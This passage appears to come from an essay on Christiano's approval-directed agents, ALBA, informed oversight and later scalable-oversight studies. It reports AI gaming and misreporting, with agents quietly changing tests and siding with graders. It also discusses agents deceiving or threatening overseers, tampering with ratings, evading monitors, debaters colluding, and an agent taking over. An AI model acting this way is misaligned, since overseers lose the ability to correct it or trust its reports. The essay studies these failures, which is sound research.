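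Efficacy means that Hugh, with his helpers, can judge a proposal as if he were as smart as they are. Christiano needed Hugh to be able to tell whether a recommendation was good, not just follow it, since following recommendations makes anyone with an AI system trivially as smart as the system. The helpers also have to learn to help him judge without a set of correct answers to learn from. Hugh can train them however he likes, but all the direction has to come from his own choices.

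These two conditions are almost trivial when Hugh can let the system try the task and look at the result. The system doesn't need to explain a Tetris move, for example. Explanations become necessary when a person can't tell whether the system has succeeded, when the task takes years, or when trying it would give the system a chance to interfere with the judging.

Soundness means that A can't learn to make bad proposals that survive every criticism. Christiano distinguished failures that people can recover from, such as a lie that B then exposes, from failures that they can't, such as A threatening Hugh, or breaking into the computer that records the ratings and entering its own before anyone consults B. Hugh can run the procedure to see which tricks cause recoverable failures and block them, but he can't use trial and error for the unrecoverable ones, because even a few may be too many.

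Christiano's best argument for soundness appears in *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, which discusses a closely related scheme. He suspected that pointing out a trick is easier than carrying it out. For example, someone who couldn't write a convincing fraudulent letter could still notice that it asks for a password. If this holds generally, a weaker or more restricted helper can warn Hugh about a stronger A. Christiano believed it mainly because he hadn't come across a counterexample, which is fairly weak evidence when the opponent is an AI system that nobody has built yet.

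He suggested testing it with staged arguments in which one side has to defend an obviously false claim but gets more time, more information or a richer way to communicate. If that side wins, people have found a weakness with little harm done. A learner trained to maximize reward only in the current episode has no reason to save its best trick for a more important occasion, so it should use that trick in the test.

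The worst case Christiano could imagine was one in which people can't make sense of the best plan or the process that produced it, and nobody can tell whether the plan is safe until afterwards. Using AI systems that reason in more understandable ways wouldn't make the plan safe then. He thought this case was unlikely but had no compelling argument against it, and he wrote that he probably wouldn't want to rely on the scheme.

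Christiano had already dropped one safeguard by the time he published the A and B version. He had recommended that a filter C, slightly less intelligent than A and B, read anything they wrote before the overseer saw it. He called such filters watchdogs. *Challenges for safe AI from RL* describes a similar idea, in which another AI checks each message for attempts at manipulation before a person reads it. A filter too simple to scheme seemed safe to trust, but A and B may implicitly communicate with C. If C responded to cues in A's messages, its behaviour would partly reflect A's intelligence. C's own limitations would no longer guarantee that it was safe, and it would have no advantage over B. Christiano removed the watchdogs and said that the episode "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

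### Code that someone could have written

Christiano emphasised that the proposal corresponded to "some code we could literally write today", which he considered unusual among safety schemes for very capable AI. This is true of the loop, since a competent programmer could write code in an afternoon to draw a random number, pass a proposal from one program to another and record a score of +1 or −1. Christiano acknowledged that the hard part was writing A and B. Standard methods applied, but the problem was a difficult instance, and he expected the result to perform worse than the best existing systems in most areas. Getting it to work well would probably mean changing the design beyond recognition.

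Simple learners trained on approval already existed. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person watched a program play Tetris and rewarded or punished its moves. The program learned to predict the person's ratings and chose the move it expected the person to rate highest. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average, and it learned about ten times faster than the best programs that taught themselves. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the original version counted only the immediate rating. The program didn't have to plan ahead because the trainer could consider where a move would lead when rating it.

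This is very close to Arthur's rule, which Christiano proposed six years later. The overseer differs, because a Tetris trainer judges each move at a glance, and nobody has to explain the move or argue about it. One reader of *Recent AI safety work* suggested a modest start, using logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to predict whether people would approve of an action. The reader compared this with models that predict whether a customer will buy something. Christiano had told another reader, "You can implement it now".

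In 2015, nobody could have built the helpers in step 4, because they have to understand a proposal, find its faults and discuss them with Hugh. No system at the time could hold a useful discussion on almost any subject. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano wrote that many researchers wanted to extract understandable decisions from trained models, but he knew of no work that used supervised learning to do it. He thought the main obstacle was the expense of human feedback. People can't prepare good explanations in advance, because the right explanation depends on the algorithm being explained. He also knew of no research on using one version of a learner to help people understand the next.

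Nobody seems to have trained a version of the full protocol by the end of 2016. MIRI's research agenda from that year (Taylor et al., 2016) listed robust imitation of humans and training RL systems to help an overseer assess them as open problems. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) sketched code for ALBA, the scheme that grew out of these posts. The code imported a reinforcement learner from a module called "capabilities", as if one were already available, and another slide was headed "Many problems to solve".

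The claim holds for a toy version in which a person can judge each action without help. The part meant to make the scheme work for AI systems smarter than their overseers was not yet feasible.

### Learning from human preferences

Some of the simpler ideas in *Efficient feedback* were later built. Christiano's example there is a question-answering system. Developers can train it to copy answers written by people, but this treats every answer that differs from the human one as equally wrong, and the system never learns to beat the people it copies. It also won't learn to admit when it doesn't know something that everyone knows. Developers could instead have people rate the system's own answers, but that takes a lot of human time, and the ratings go out of date as the system changes. Christiano suggested training a second model, an evaluator, to predict the ratings and using it to train the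 first. He also suggested comparing answers instead of scoring them, because scoring has to get stricter as the system improves, while "this answer is better than that one" keeps the same meaning.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, put both suggestions into practice at OpenAI and DeepMind. Their method trains two neural networks. One is the policy, which chooses the agent's actions. The other, the reward model, estimates how much a person would like what the agent is doing at each moment. Three processes run at the same time:

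- The policy acts, and ordinary RL adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
- The system picks pairs of short video clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better, or that they are equally good or impossible to compare.
- Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the person's choices.

To turn comparisons into rewards, the researchers assumed that a person is more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If the reward model gives the two clips totals of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

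exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted chance that the person chooses the first clip is about 73%. If the person chooses the second clip, training lowers the first clip's total and raises the second's. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict the chance that a player wins from the gap between the two players' ratings. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because even someone looking at two very different clips occasionally presses the wrong key. This lowers the 73% to about 71%.

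The system trained several reward models and showed the person pairs of clips on which the models disagreed. This was meant to save the person's time, but in some tasks it made the results worse.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks. For each task, contractors read a description of one or two sentences and compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, at three to five seconds per pair. The robotics agents learned from 700 comparisons each, or about 35 to 60 minutes of work. The agents never saw the true score, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behaviour. The agents learned most of the tasks from between fifteen minutes and five hours of feedback. On some tasks they did better than agents trained on the true score, possibly because people reward progress that the score ignores. The researchers also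 taught behaviours that had no score, including doing a backflip and driving with the flow of traffic, with about an hour of feedback each.

This is a much better result than anyone had obtained from human feedback on tasks this complex. As in the A and B protocol, a person checks a small sample of the agent's behaviour, a learned model stands in for the person the rest of the time, and nobody writes the goal down. The researchers also had to keep collecting comparisons during training to stop the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model.

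But the agent is goal-directed. It maximises the sum of predicted rewards over time, so it will accept a low reward now for a higher one later, which Arthur never does. The person judges what the agent has already done, rather than a proposal it has yet to carry out, and spends three to five seconds on each judgement instead of a few hours at a desk. The person doesn't need help judging a backflip, since anyone can see whether the robot lands on its feet. Christiano and colleagues could train the system in 2017 because they had chosen tasks for which explicability and efficacy, two of the three hopes, were trivial.

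Other researchers that year stayed closer to rating single actions. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person oversee an Atari agent for four hours and step in to prevent disasters. They then trained a supervised learner to imitate the person's decisions about when to step in. It does roughly B's job, except that it checks every action. *Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the Tetris method to deep networks that learn from images. It treated each human rating as a judgement of one action in one situation, which is a more literal version of approval-direction than learning from clips.

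Most later work followed the clip-based approach. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), from DeepMind, set out a general programme of learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then optimising it with RL.

### From single answers to long tasks

Language model developers later adopted the 2017 method. People compare two answers to the same question, a reward model learns their preferences, and RL trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Other language models now supply many of the ratings. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano had imagined a system that answers questions and improves from ratings of its answers, and such systems became widely used.

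Training a chatbot on human ratings comes fairly close to approval-direction when the chatbot answers one question at a time. Each answer is a single action with its own rating, and the model gains nothing by setting up a better rating for a later conversation. The main differences are in the judging. Raters usually spend minutes rather than hours on an answer, and the reward model combines the opinions of many people who may not resemble the user. Training also mostly ends before the public starts using the model, so the model does what raters would have liked if the question had come up in training, which is the definition that Christiano found unsatisfying. Within an answer, the model is trained to choose each word for the rating of the whole, and nobody approves the individual words or reasoning steps.

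The resemblance is much weaker for models that work as agents. Suppose a model spends two hours fixing a program, runs 500 commands, and then receives a single score from an automated test. The score depends on the commands' combined result, and training credits all 500, including any that quietly changed the test. Under the A and B protocol, about five of those commands would have gone to B, who would have judged whether each was a sensible next step. Training on the final score instead rewards whatever gets the program past the test, so passing the test becomes an outcome for the agent to bring about.

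MONA, which trains on approval of each step, avoided this kind of multi-step cheating in the 2025 experiments. Ordinary RL produced the late o3 snapshots that sided with their grader.

Developers now have models that can say in plain English why they want to run a command, and they can ask another model to argue against it. They could therefore build step 4 of the protocol with real helpers, which nobody could do in 2015. Explicability requires an explanation from which Hugh can tell whether the action is right, but not an honest account of A's motives. That is enough if the explanation includes everything that matters. If A knows something that makes the action dangerous and leaves it out, Hugh depends on B or a helper knowing it too.

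## Overseers built from earlier agents

Hugh doesn't get smarter as his AI system improves. Helpers can compensate for this, but the protocol with a proposer and a challenger didn't specify where Hugh would find helpers he could trust. Christiano worked on this question for much of 2016 and proposed building each new overseer out of the agent that the previous overseer had trained.

Christiano gave a journalist an everyday example of the problem that October. *Supervising AI Growth* (Davey, 2016) describes a phone that interrupts its owner's call with a calendar alert. As long as phones are simple, the owner's annoyance is good evidence that the phone made a mistake. Once the phone understands the effects of interruptions much better than its owner does, he may be annoyed only because he doesn't know what he would have missed. More time to judge a decision helps, just as an amateur can make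 sense of a stronger player's chess move by studying it for a few hours. But Christiano expected AI systems to eventually surpass people at basically everything, and people would then need other AI systems to help them judge.

He had suggested as much on 21 December 2014, in a short follow-up to the first post, where he defined Hugh's rating of an action as whatever Hugh would say if Arthur asked him about it instead of acting. Hugh may consult Arthur before he answers. He oversees that Arthur too, with the help of another Arthur, and so on. Nobody has to build the whole chain, because developers can ask the real Hugh about a small random sample of Arthur's actions and train a model on his answers. As Arthur improves, Hugh and Arthur together give better ratings, and Arthur learns from those.

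Arthur helps Hugh rate Arthur's own advice. If Arthur picks up a habit of misleading Hugh, the misled Hugh rates misleading advice highly, and Arthur learns to give more of it. Christiano acknowledged in 2017 that a single agent that helps set its own rewards can get stuck in this state. He suggested that Hugh should sometimes judge without the agent, or consult an older version of it. ALBA, which he published on 23 February 2016, avoids the problem by keeping the overseer and the trainee separate.

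### The two sequences

ALBA produces a sequence of fast agents, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and a sequence of slower but more capable agents, B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on. B₀ is a human, called Hugh.

| Agent | How the designers make it | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| B₀ | Hugh himself | An hour |
| A₁ | Train a fast learner on B₀'s ratings | A second |
| B₁ | Let A₁ work on each decision for a long time | An hour |
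| A₂ | Train a fast learner on B₁'s ratings | A second |
| B₂ | Let A₂ work on each decision for a long time | An hour |

Amplification, which Christiano at first called bootstrapping, is the step from an A to a B. Suppose Hugh wants to know whether his new lease is worse than the old one, and each is a hundred pages long. If A₁ has one second, it glances at the first page and guesses. To amplify A₁, the designers put it in charge of a computation with a large external memory. At each step, A₁ sees the question and a small part of the memory, and chooses one operation, such as reading a page or writing a note. It might write a line about each page of both leases, compare the notes, reread the three clauses that differ and then answer. The whole process, which is B₁, takes a few hundred steps, and A₁ can do each of them. Christiano made a similar point about chess in 2014, suggesting that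 Hugh could approve many small steps of a search whose result he would never have found himself.

The step from a B to the next A is called distillation. B₁ is too slow for everyday use, so the designers train a new fast agent, A₂, by reinforcement learning, with B₁'s rating of each action as the reward. Like Arthur, A₂ aims only for a high rating on its current action. The designers also throttle A₂, limiting its size or computing power so that it ends up weaker than B₁, its overseer. Throttling matters most in the first round, because a strong enough learner with no limit might become able to fool Hugh before a smarter overseer exists.

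In Christiano's January 2017 slides, a person stays involved after the first round. The expert and the trained agent work together and think for longer to find better decisions, then train the next agent.

### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

The scheme is practical only if B rates very little of what A does. If B takes a thousand times as long as A, rating every attempt takes a thousand times as much computation as making the attempts. Christiano therefore needed semi-supervised RL, in which the learner should try to do well on every attempt but sees its reward on only a small share of them. One way to do this is to train another model to predict the missing ratings, like the reward model of 2017.

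In a post from March 2017, Christiano estimated the extra cost of training by adding two parts. One is the slowdown from learning a reward and making the agent reliable. The other is the share of attempts that the overseer rates, multiplied by how many times more the overseer costs than the agent. He said he would be happy with something like

10% + 0.01% × 1,000 = 20%.

Here B rates one attempt in 10,000. If the learner needed ratings on one attempt in 100, the second part would be 1,000% and training would take about eleven times as much computation.

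Each generation also needs its own training. Ten generations would take ten times as long to train as one if each took equally long, but if each took a fifth as long as its successor, all the earlier ones together would add only about 25% to the last one's training time. Christiano cared about this extra time because of competition. In his slides, he set the goal of an "aligned analog" for each kind of AI system, nearly as efficient as the original, and warned that developers would otherwise have an incentive to skimp on alignment.

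### Two lemmas and an induction

Christiano's case for ALBA's safety depends on two claims, which he called lemmas:

- **Bootstrapping lemma.** If Aₙ is aligned, then Bₙ is aligned.
- **Oversight lemma.** If Bₙ is aligned, then Aₙ₊₁ is aligned.

Hugh is aligned with himself, so by the oversight lemma A₁ is aligned with him, and by the bootstrapping lemma B₁ is too. Repeating these two steps extends the conclusion to A₂, then B₂, and so on for as many rounds as the designers run. Neither lemma has a proof. A year later, Christiano wrote that he had not yet formalised either claim, and that it might not be possible to do so completely.

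The bootstrapping lemma relies on the fact that Bₙ contains only Aₙ's decisions. If Aₙ chooses each step to help Hugh, it is hard to see where a wish to harm him would come from. But Davey compares a powerful machine of this kind to a large organisation, which may pursue goals that people wouldn't like when its work is too complex for any of them to understand. Bₙ could likewise produce a bad result, even if Aₙ meant well at every step, when nobody can see how the steps fit together.

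The oversight lemma relies on Bₙ being smarter than Aₙ₊₁, the agent it trains. If Bₙ can detect any trick Aₙ₊₁ could think of, Aₙ₊₁ can best earn a high rating by doing what Bₙ wants, which is to help Hugh. Christiano considered this the weakest step in the argument, because A might notice something B overlooked.

### Informed oversight

Suppose Aₙ₊₁ writes an essay by copying a chapter from an obscure book that it saw during training. Bₙ is a better writer and critic, but it hasn't seen the book, so it gives the essay a high rating. If Bₙ has time to search a thousand of a million possible books, it finds the source one time in a thousand. Aₙ₊₁ is weaker but has an advantage, because Bₙ lacks information about how the essay was produced.

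Christiano called this problem informed oversight in a post of 1 April 2016. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states it more formally. Agent A produces an output *y*, whose real value to the overseer is *U(y)*, and receives the reward *B(y)*. If *B(y)* is an efficient estimate of *U(y)* relative to A, meaning that A can't predict any error in it, then maximising the reward is the same, from A's point of view, as maximising the real value. The copied essay breaks this condition because A can tell that the reward for it is too high. Arbital describes the problem as "a serious obstacle" to approval-directed agents.

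One response is to let B inspect A's internals as well as its output, so that B can see the copying happen. Another is to train A to provide extra information that helps B judge, which is close to one of the open problems Taylor et al. listed.

### Errors that multiply

The induction also assumes that each agent is aligned all the time, when a trained agent would at best be aligned nearly all the time. Suppose that each of Aₙ's answers is bad with probability *e*, that Bₙ consults Aₙ *k* times, and that one bad answer spoils the run. All *k* answers are good with probability (1 − *e*)ᵏ, so the error rate of Bₙ is

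*e′* = 1 − (1 − *e*)ᵏ.

If *k* = 1,000 and Aₙ has an error rate of one in a million, Bₙ fails about 0.1% of the time. If distillation gives Aₙ₊₁ that same 0.1% failure rate, Bₙ₊₁ fails about 63% of the time, and the generation after that almost always fails. Starting with an agent a thousand times more reliable delays this by only one generation.

This model is pessimistic, since many mistakes do little harm and a careful process can catch some of them. Christiano also thought that approval-direction had some built-in protection against mistakes. If ratings run from 0 to 1 and the overseer gives a nonsensical rating 1% of the time, an action's average rating changes by at most 0.01, so an agent that learns from average ratings will still avoid an action that the overseer would normally rate very low. An imitation learner lacks this protection because it copies the nonsensical 1% too. The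 protection works only if the overseer's failures are random. If the overseer always fails on the same 1% of actions, an agent looking for high ratings will find those actions, and the problem becomes informed oversight again.

In October 2016 Christiano proposed a more general remedy called reliability amplification. For example, three copies of the agent could talk, each propose an action, and choose at random among the proposals with the most approval votes. If each copy is bad 1% of the time, two or more are bad only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time, and picking at random from the three proposals in those cases would bring the failure rate back to about 1%. The method therefore improves reliability only if the two good copies recognise the bad proposal more often than chance. If they reject it nine times out of ten, the total failure rate drops to about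 0.3%.

Whether voting keeps up with amplification depends on the starting point. The next table assumes that *k* is 1,000, that the three copies vote once after each round of amplification, and, as a best case, that two good copies always outvote a bad one.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voting | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
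| Voting | 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 27 in a million | 0.2% | 96% |
| Voting | 1 in ten million | 3 in 100 million | 3 in a billion | 2 in 100 billion | Under 1 in a trillion |

Errors shrink from round to round if the error rate is below about one in three million, and grow if it is higher. Christiano wrote more generally that the method should work if the initial error rate is small enough. He thought this was plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

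He also listed conditions that could fail. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the good copies can't agree on which good answer to give, voting doesn't help. If the bad copy is much cleverer than the others, it may persuade them. A reader pointed out that voting makes things worse on any question the agent usually gets wrong. For example, if each copy fails 60% of the time, a majority of three fails about 65% of the time. Copies of one neural network are likely to share blind spots, so this seems to me the most serious gap in the scheme.

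### Humans consulting copies of themselves

A month before ALBA, Christiano had described the ideal that such a sequence approaches. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so he is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym in a style that Yudkowsky had suggested. At the time he thought it was the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgement precisely. He also defined a version based on approval, in which the machine gives whichever answer Hugh would rate highest after consulting the machine. He guessed that this version could probably match the full ability of the underlying learning algorithm, and that the imitating version probably couldn't.

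In October 2016 he treated making an agent smarter by running it for longer as a separate problem, which he called capability amplification. In his example, a question-answering system can't answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. It can answer that solubility is the amount that dissolves in a given quantity of water, and that a litre dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks for these three facts can work out that sugar is about six times as soluble.

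Some tasks may not break into pieces like this. Christiano imagined a team writing a good textbook on general relativity, where each member works for one day and has never seen calculus. Nobody can learn the theory in a day, so the team would have to write correct sentences about it with the understanding spread across many people who each lack it. He called such a barrier an obstruction, a level of ability that no amount of amplification can get past. He thought amplification might contain the hardest part of the alignment problem, and advised machine learning researchers against starting there.

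Christiano also wrote the whole scheme as a program, in a code repository called *alba*. Its instructions describe the system as theoretical and explain that the code is there to make the proposal precise. The function that builds the agents is short. The "capabilities" file holds only stand-ins for powerful AI that didn't exist, including a learner whose overseer can see inside it, so the program assumes informed oversight. A second version replaces the learner with a table that memorises Hugh's answers and asks him about anything new. It runs, but the instructions say "good luck getting it to do anything". They also warn that the system has "a number of deal-breaking problems" and would not be aligned if someone connected it to powerful AI.

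### Armstrong: aligned up to what capacity?

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in 2017 that it makes no sense to call an agent aligned without saying how powerful it is. His post, *ALBA*, is named after a scheme in which a human, Hugh, trains an agent A₁, amplification turns A₁ into B₁, B₁ trains A₂, and so on. Let *r* be a reward function that matches human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in a few strange ones that people have thought of. If nobody looks for exotic test cases, the agents' rewards can at best get closer and closer to *r*.

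Eventually some Aₙ is powerful enough to take over. Its overseer, Bₙ₋₁, fully agrees with the takeover because both follow *r*. Aₙ then pushes the world into circumstances where *r* no longer matches human happiness. For example, if *r* depended on how often people report being happy, it would be a decent guide until an agent could make people report anything. No single round went wrong; the flaw was already in A₁, and arguably in Hugh, but did no harm until the agents had enough power.

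Christiano replied in the comments on Armstrong's *ALBA* that the objection fails if "aligned" means that the agent is "trying its best to do what we want". If people can see that maximising *r* would take control away from them, an overseer that chooses *r* as its successor's target has failed to do what they want. He added that someone can try to help a person, or even an alien, without knowing exactly what they value. He wanted the agent to have this attitude on every input, including strange ones. He regarded the possibility that a trained agent would lose it in unfamiliar situations as a general problem of making machine learning reliable, which researchers could work on separately. In an interview on Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), he called the property "intent alignment".

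Another commenter pointed out that ALBA's agents maximise only their next rating, so they can plan no better than their overseers can judge. Where *r* is a poor guide, the agents should be too incompetent to take over the world. A more pessimistic reader expected that agents would usually fail by pursuing a target that conflicts with human interests in ways nobody notices until the effects appear.

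Christiano's definition answers Armstrong's example, but the induction then depends on the idea of "trying", which is hard to test. As with o3 and its grader, an agent that wants good ratings behaves like one that wants to help Hugh whenever Hugh judges well. Christiano thought it very reasonable to question his abstractions and said his whole approach might well break down at those abstractions. Armstrong thought ALBA was good in practice and had problems only in principle. Christiano answered that he was happy not to be in the running for "good in practice".

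### Taylor: learning and reasoning

Jessica Taylor, the lead author of MIRI's 2016 agenda, wrote *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* in 2017, after leaving the institute. She liked the programme's ambition, since it tried to solve the whole problem while other agendas listed research questions. But she thought that ALBA could only match rivals whose abilities came from learning, which needs feedback. Feedback is plentiful in object recognition, where someone can say whether a picture shows a cat, but not in philosophy, because whoever gives the feedback must already have a way of reasoning about the question. "Agents don't just learn, they reason," she wrote. A rival might build a powerful system by copying the organisation of the brain or by understanding reasoning well enough to program it, and ALBA would have no equivalent.

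She also doubted that anyone could analyse the lemmas formally. Showing that amplification works would require a mathematical model of Hugh as a reasoner with limited time and computing power. Nobody had a model of agents for which HCH would work, and even with one, it would be hard to show that humans fit it. Informed oversight has the same difficulty. The remaining option was to argue that each part is plausible, but she had found such arguments hard to act on because they rarely come with a model strong enough to prove anything.

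Christiano agreed that AI has sources other than learning, but replied that learning was the main component of powerful AI at the time and posed harder safety problems than the other techniques. He said that learning was also where he got stuck when he tried to analyse the alternatives, including evolution. He didn't expect a formal proof of the lemmas. He hoped for an argument from plausible empirical assumptions backed by very good evidence, and thought he could reason about how hard a process optimises without modelling human thought in detail. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the programme, doubted that such evidence could ever justify much confidence.

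Later developments have favoured the bet on learning. The strongest AI systems are trained neural networks, and they learned to reason through long problems in training, which blurs Taylor's contrast between learning and reasoning. Her point about feedback has proved more accurate. Models improve most easily where a program can check their answers, as in mathematics and code, and there is no such program for philosophy. She was also right that the lemmas would be hard to prove.

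On 19 May 2018, MIRI (2018) published a longer critique by Yudkowsky that covered both ALBA and its successor, iterated distillation and amplification. His general complaint was that each of Christiano's answers settled one difficulty but seemed to make another worse, so Yudkowsky couldn't find one consistent version in which everything worked.

### The 2018 experiment

OpenAI ran the first test of the idea. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, trained a neural network, X, to answer questions without giving it correct answers to learn from. An expert, H, breaks each question into smaller ones, X answers those, and H combines the results. X then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first X answers at random, so H, working alone, can answer only the simplest questions. X learns those answers, which lets H and X together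 answer slightly harder questions, and so on.

One of the five tasks gives a list that sends each number from 1 to 64 to another number, and asks where a number ends up after, for example, 32 moves. H can ask X where the number is after 16 moves, then ask where the resulting number ends up after 16 more. The other tasks are evaluating a chain of assignments, summing the values of a function, finding the distance between two points in a network, and finding the root of a tree.

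X learned all five tasks, and took modestly longer than a network trained on the correct answers. Training used about twice as much computation per question. The expert had to do much less work, because a second network learned to imitate H from tens of thousands of examples, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

The experiment tested whether a learner can keep up with an overseer that improves along with it, but it did not test the oversight lemma. X learned by copying the combined answers, not by seeking approval, so it had no reason to look for weaknesses in H's judgement. H was a short program written to split each question, and Christiano and colleagues wrote that their experiments did not address whether people can split up interesting real tasks. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei described the work as preliminary and expected later versions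 to include feedback from people.

### Scalable oversight in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now usually call this problem "scalable oversight". *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it as designing protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one, and credits the 2018 amplification paper with the point that a weaker system that can judge a stronger one can also help improve it.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, comes closest to measuring Christiano's induction. It sets language models against each other in four games where a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. It rates the players with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 400 points stronger than the opponent wins about ten games in eleven. It then calculates the odds for a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which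 becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps are individually safer, but covering the same gap in strength takes more of them.

For a final system 400 points above the first overseer, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, where the Guard judges an argument between two models. In the other three games it succeeded between 9% and 14% of the time, and the odds got worse for stronger systems. Debate did best because smarter models were better judges but no better at fooling the judge as debaters. Engels and colleagues caution that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

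These figures are far too low for a safety method, but they don't quite refute ALBA. The Guards are weaker than the systems they oversee, whereas ALBA's overseers are supposed to be stronger than their trainees because they have much longer to think. The study shows how quickly the chain of overseers fails if amplification doesn't provide that advantage.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which a judge either hears two models argue for opposite answers or consults one model, which argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with two models. People who consulted one often went wrong because it obscured the relevant evidence. This is a reason to give Hugh a challenger as well as an adviser, as Christiano's 2015 protocol did. However, a debater can make an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that the opponent can't locate.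 *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that in 2025 theorists worked out some conditions under which debates that break a question into parts remain sound despite such arguments.

There is some evidence that overseers can help with tasks they can't do themselves. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that criticism from a weak model improved a stronger one, whether the stronger model used the comments to revise an answer or trained on them. The weak model could write a useful criticism more easily than it could supply the answer or judge it. This fits Christiano's guess that pointing out a trick is easier than carrying it out, although the strong models in these experiments weren't trying to trick anyone.

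The most useful development for informed oversight has been that many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer who reads it can sometimes see directly what the agent noticed and left out. But the written reasoning can be incomplete, so an overseer who relies on it alone can miss things that matter. For example, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in training episodes where the model had written nothing about grading.

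Language models now rate other models' answers during training, which is a loose form of distillation. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known research on extending human oversight to the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research produces.

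## The dispute over whether rational agency must be understood first

All of Christiano's schemes rely on a learned part that nobody designed in detail, whether it predicts Hugh's ratings or tries to earn them. Researchers at MIRI thought the work should start instead with a theory of rational agency, meaning a mathematical account of how an ideal agent should form beliefs and make decisions. Without one, they thought, nobody could say what the learned part was supposed to be doing. Christiano thought most of that theory could wait.

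### MIRI's case for theory

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's case in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in the same year as Christiano's first post. They argued that even extensive testing wasn't enough to justify trusting a system smarter than its designers. Their example was a search program meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found this trick in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant. A much more intelligent system would find stranger tricks, some of which could be catastrophic.

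Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know exactly what problem an intelligent system is meant to solve, and why a particular system should be expected to solve it. The second question has to wait until someone has designed a system, but researchers could work on the first straight away. They compared this with the history of computer chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mechanism could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move doesn't. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, which searches the tree of possible moves and works backwards from the results. No computer can search the whole tree, but programmers can use the ideal to understand what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted someone to describe an ideal solution for general intelligence in the same way.

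Three of the gaps they listed matter most here:

- **Decision theory.** To choose well, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took each possible action, including the ones it won't take. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. The copy will make the same move, so both do better if the program cooperates. But standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, finds that defecting pays more either way, and defects. A better theory would also have to cover a copy written in another programming language, or one that matches the program only 98% of the time.
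- **Logical uncertainty.** Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A real reasoner could have the complete blueprints of a complicated machine and still not know which of two chutes a ball will come out of.
- **Reasoning about smarter successors.** An agent that builds a smarter agent can't check what the new one would do in every case, because then the new one wouldn't be smarter. It would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound, that its successor reasons in a similar way, and that the successor is therefore sound too. Results in logic from the 1930s show that formal systems that reason like this about themselves become inconsistent.

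Soares and Fallenstein feared that a poor method of making decisions might still be good enough to support a smarter-than-human system, which would then systematically act badly even if its goals were right. They also thought nobody could safely delegate these problems to AI. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision, but a system with a motive to deceive its programmers could not be trusted to design a system that tolerates programmers' mistakes.

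Christiano knew this programme well. Soares and Fallenstein cite his work on assigning probabilities to logical statements, one of MIRI's open problems.

### What the overseer decides instead

Christiano agreed that a good agent would sometimes have to face these questions. He thought an approval-directed agent could work with provisional answers, because it defers to its overseer about which ones to keep.

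The choice of a prior shows how approval-direction avoids the lock-in that worried Christiano in 2014. An agent with a fixed goal and a badly chosen prior would want any successor it builds to use the same prior, because it treats that prior as correct. An approval-directed agent would instead consider which prior Hugh would want the successor to have. Similarly, if the best available decision theory recommends an action that people can recognise as repugnant, Hugh would rate that action low. The designers don't have to decide whether a single number can represent human values, or what to do about tiny probabilities. They also don't need a theory of how a machine fits into the world that contains it, because the agent only has to learn that Hugh would disapprove of it damaging its own hardware.

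In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano concluded that proving a system picks the actions Hugh would rate highest would be about as reassuring as proving it maximises a good utility function. Building either system would be very hard, but he didn't see how a better theory of rational agency would help.

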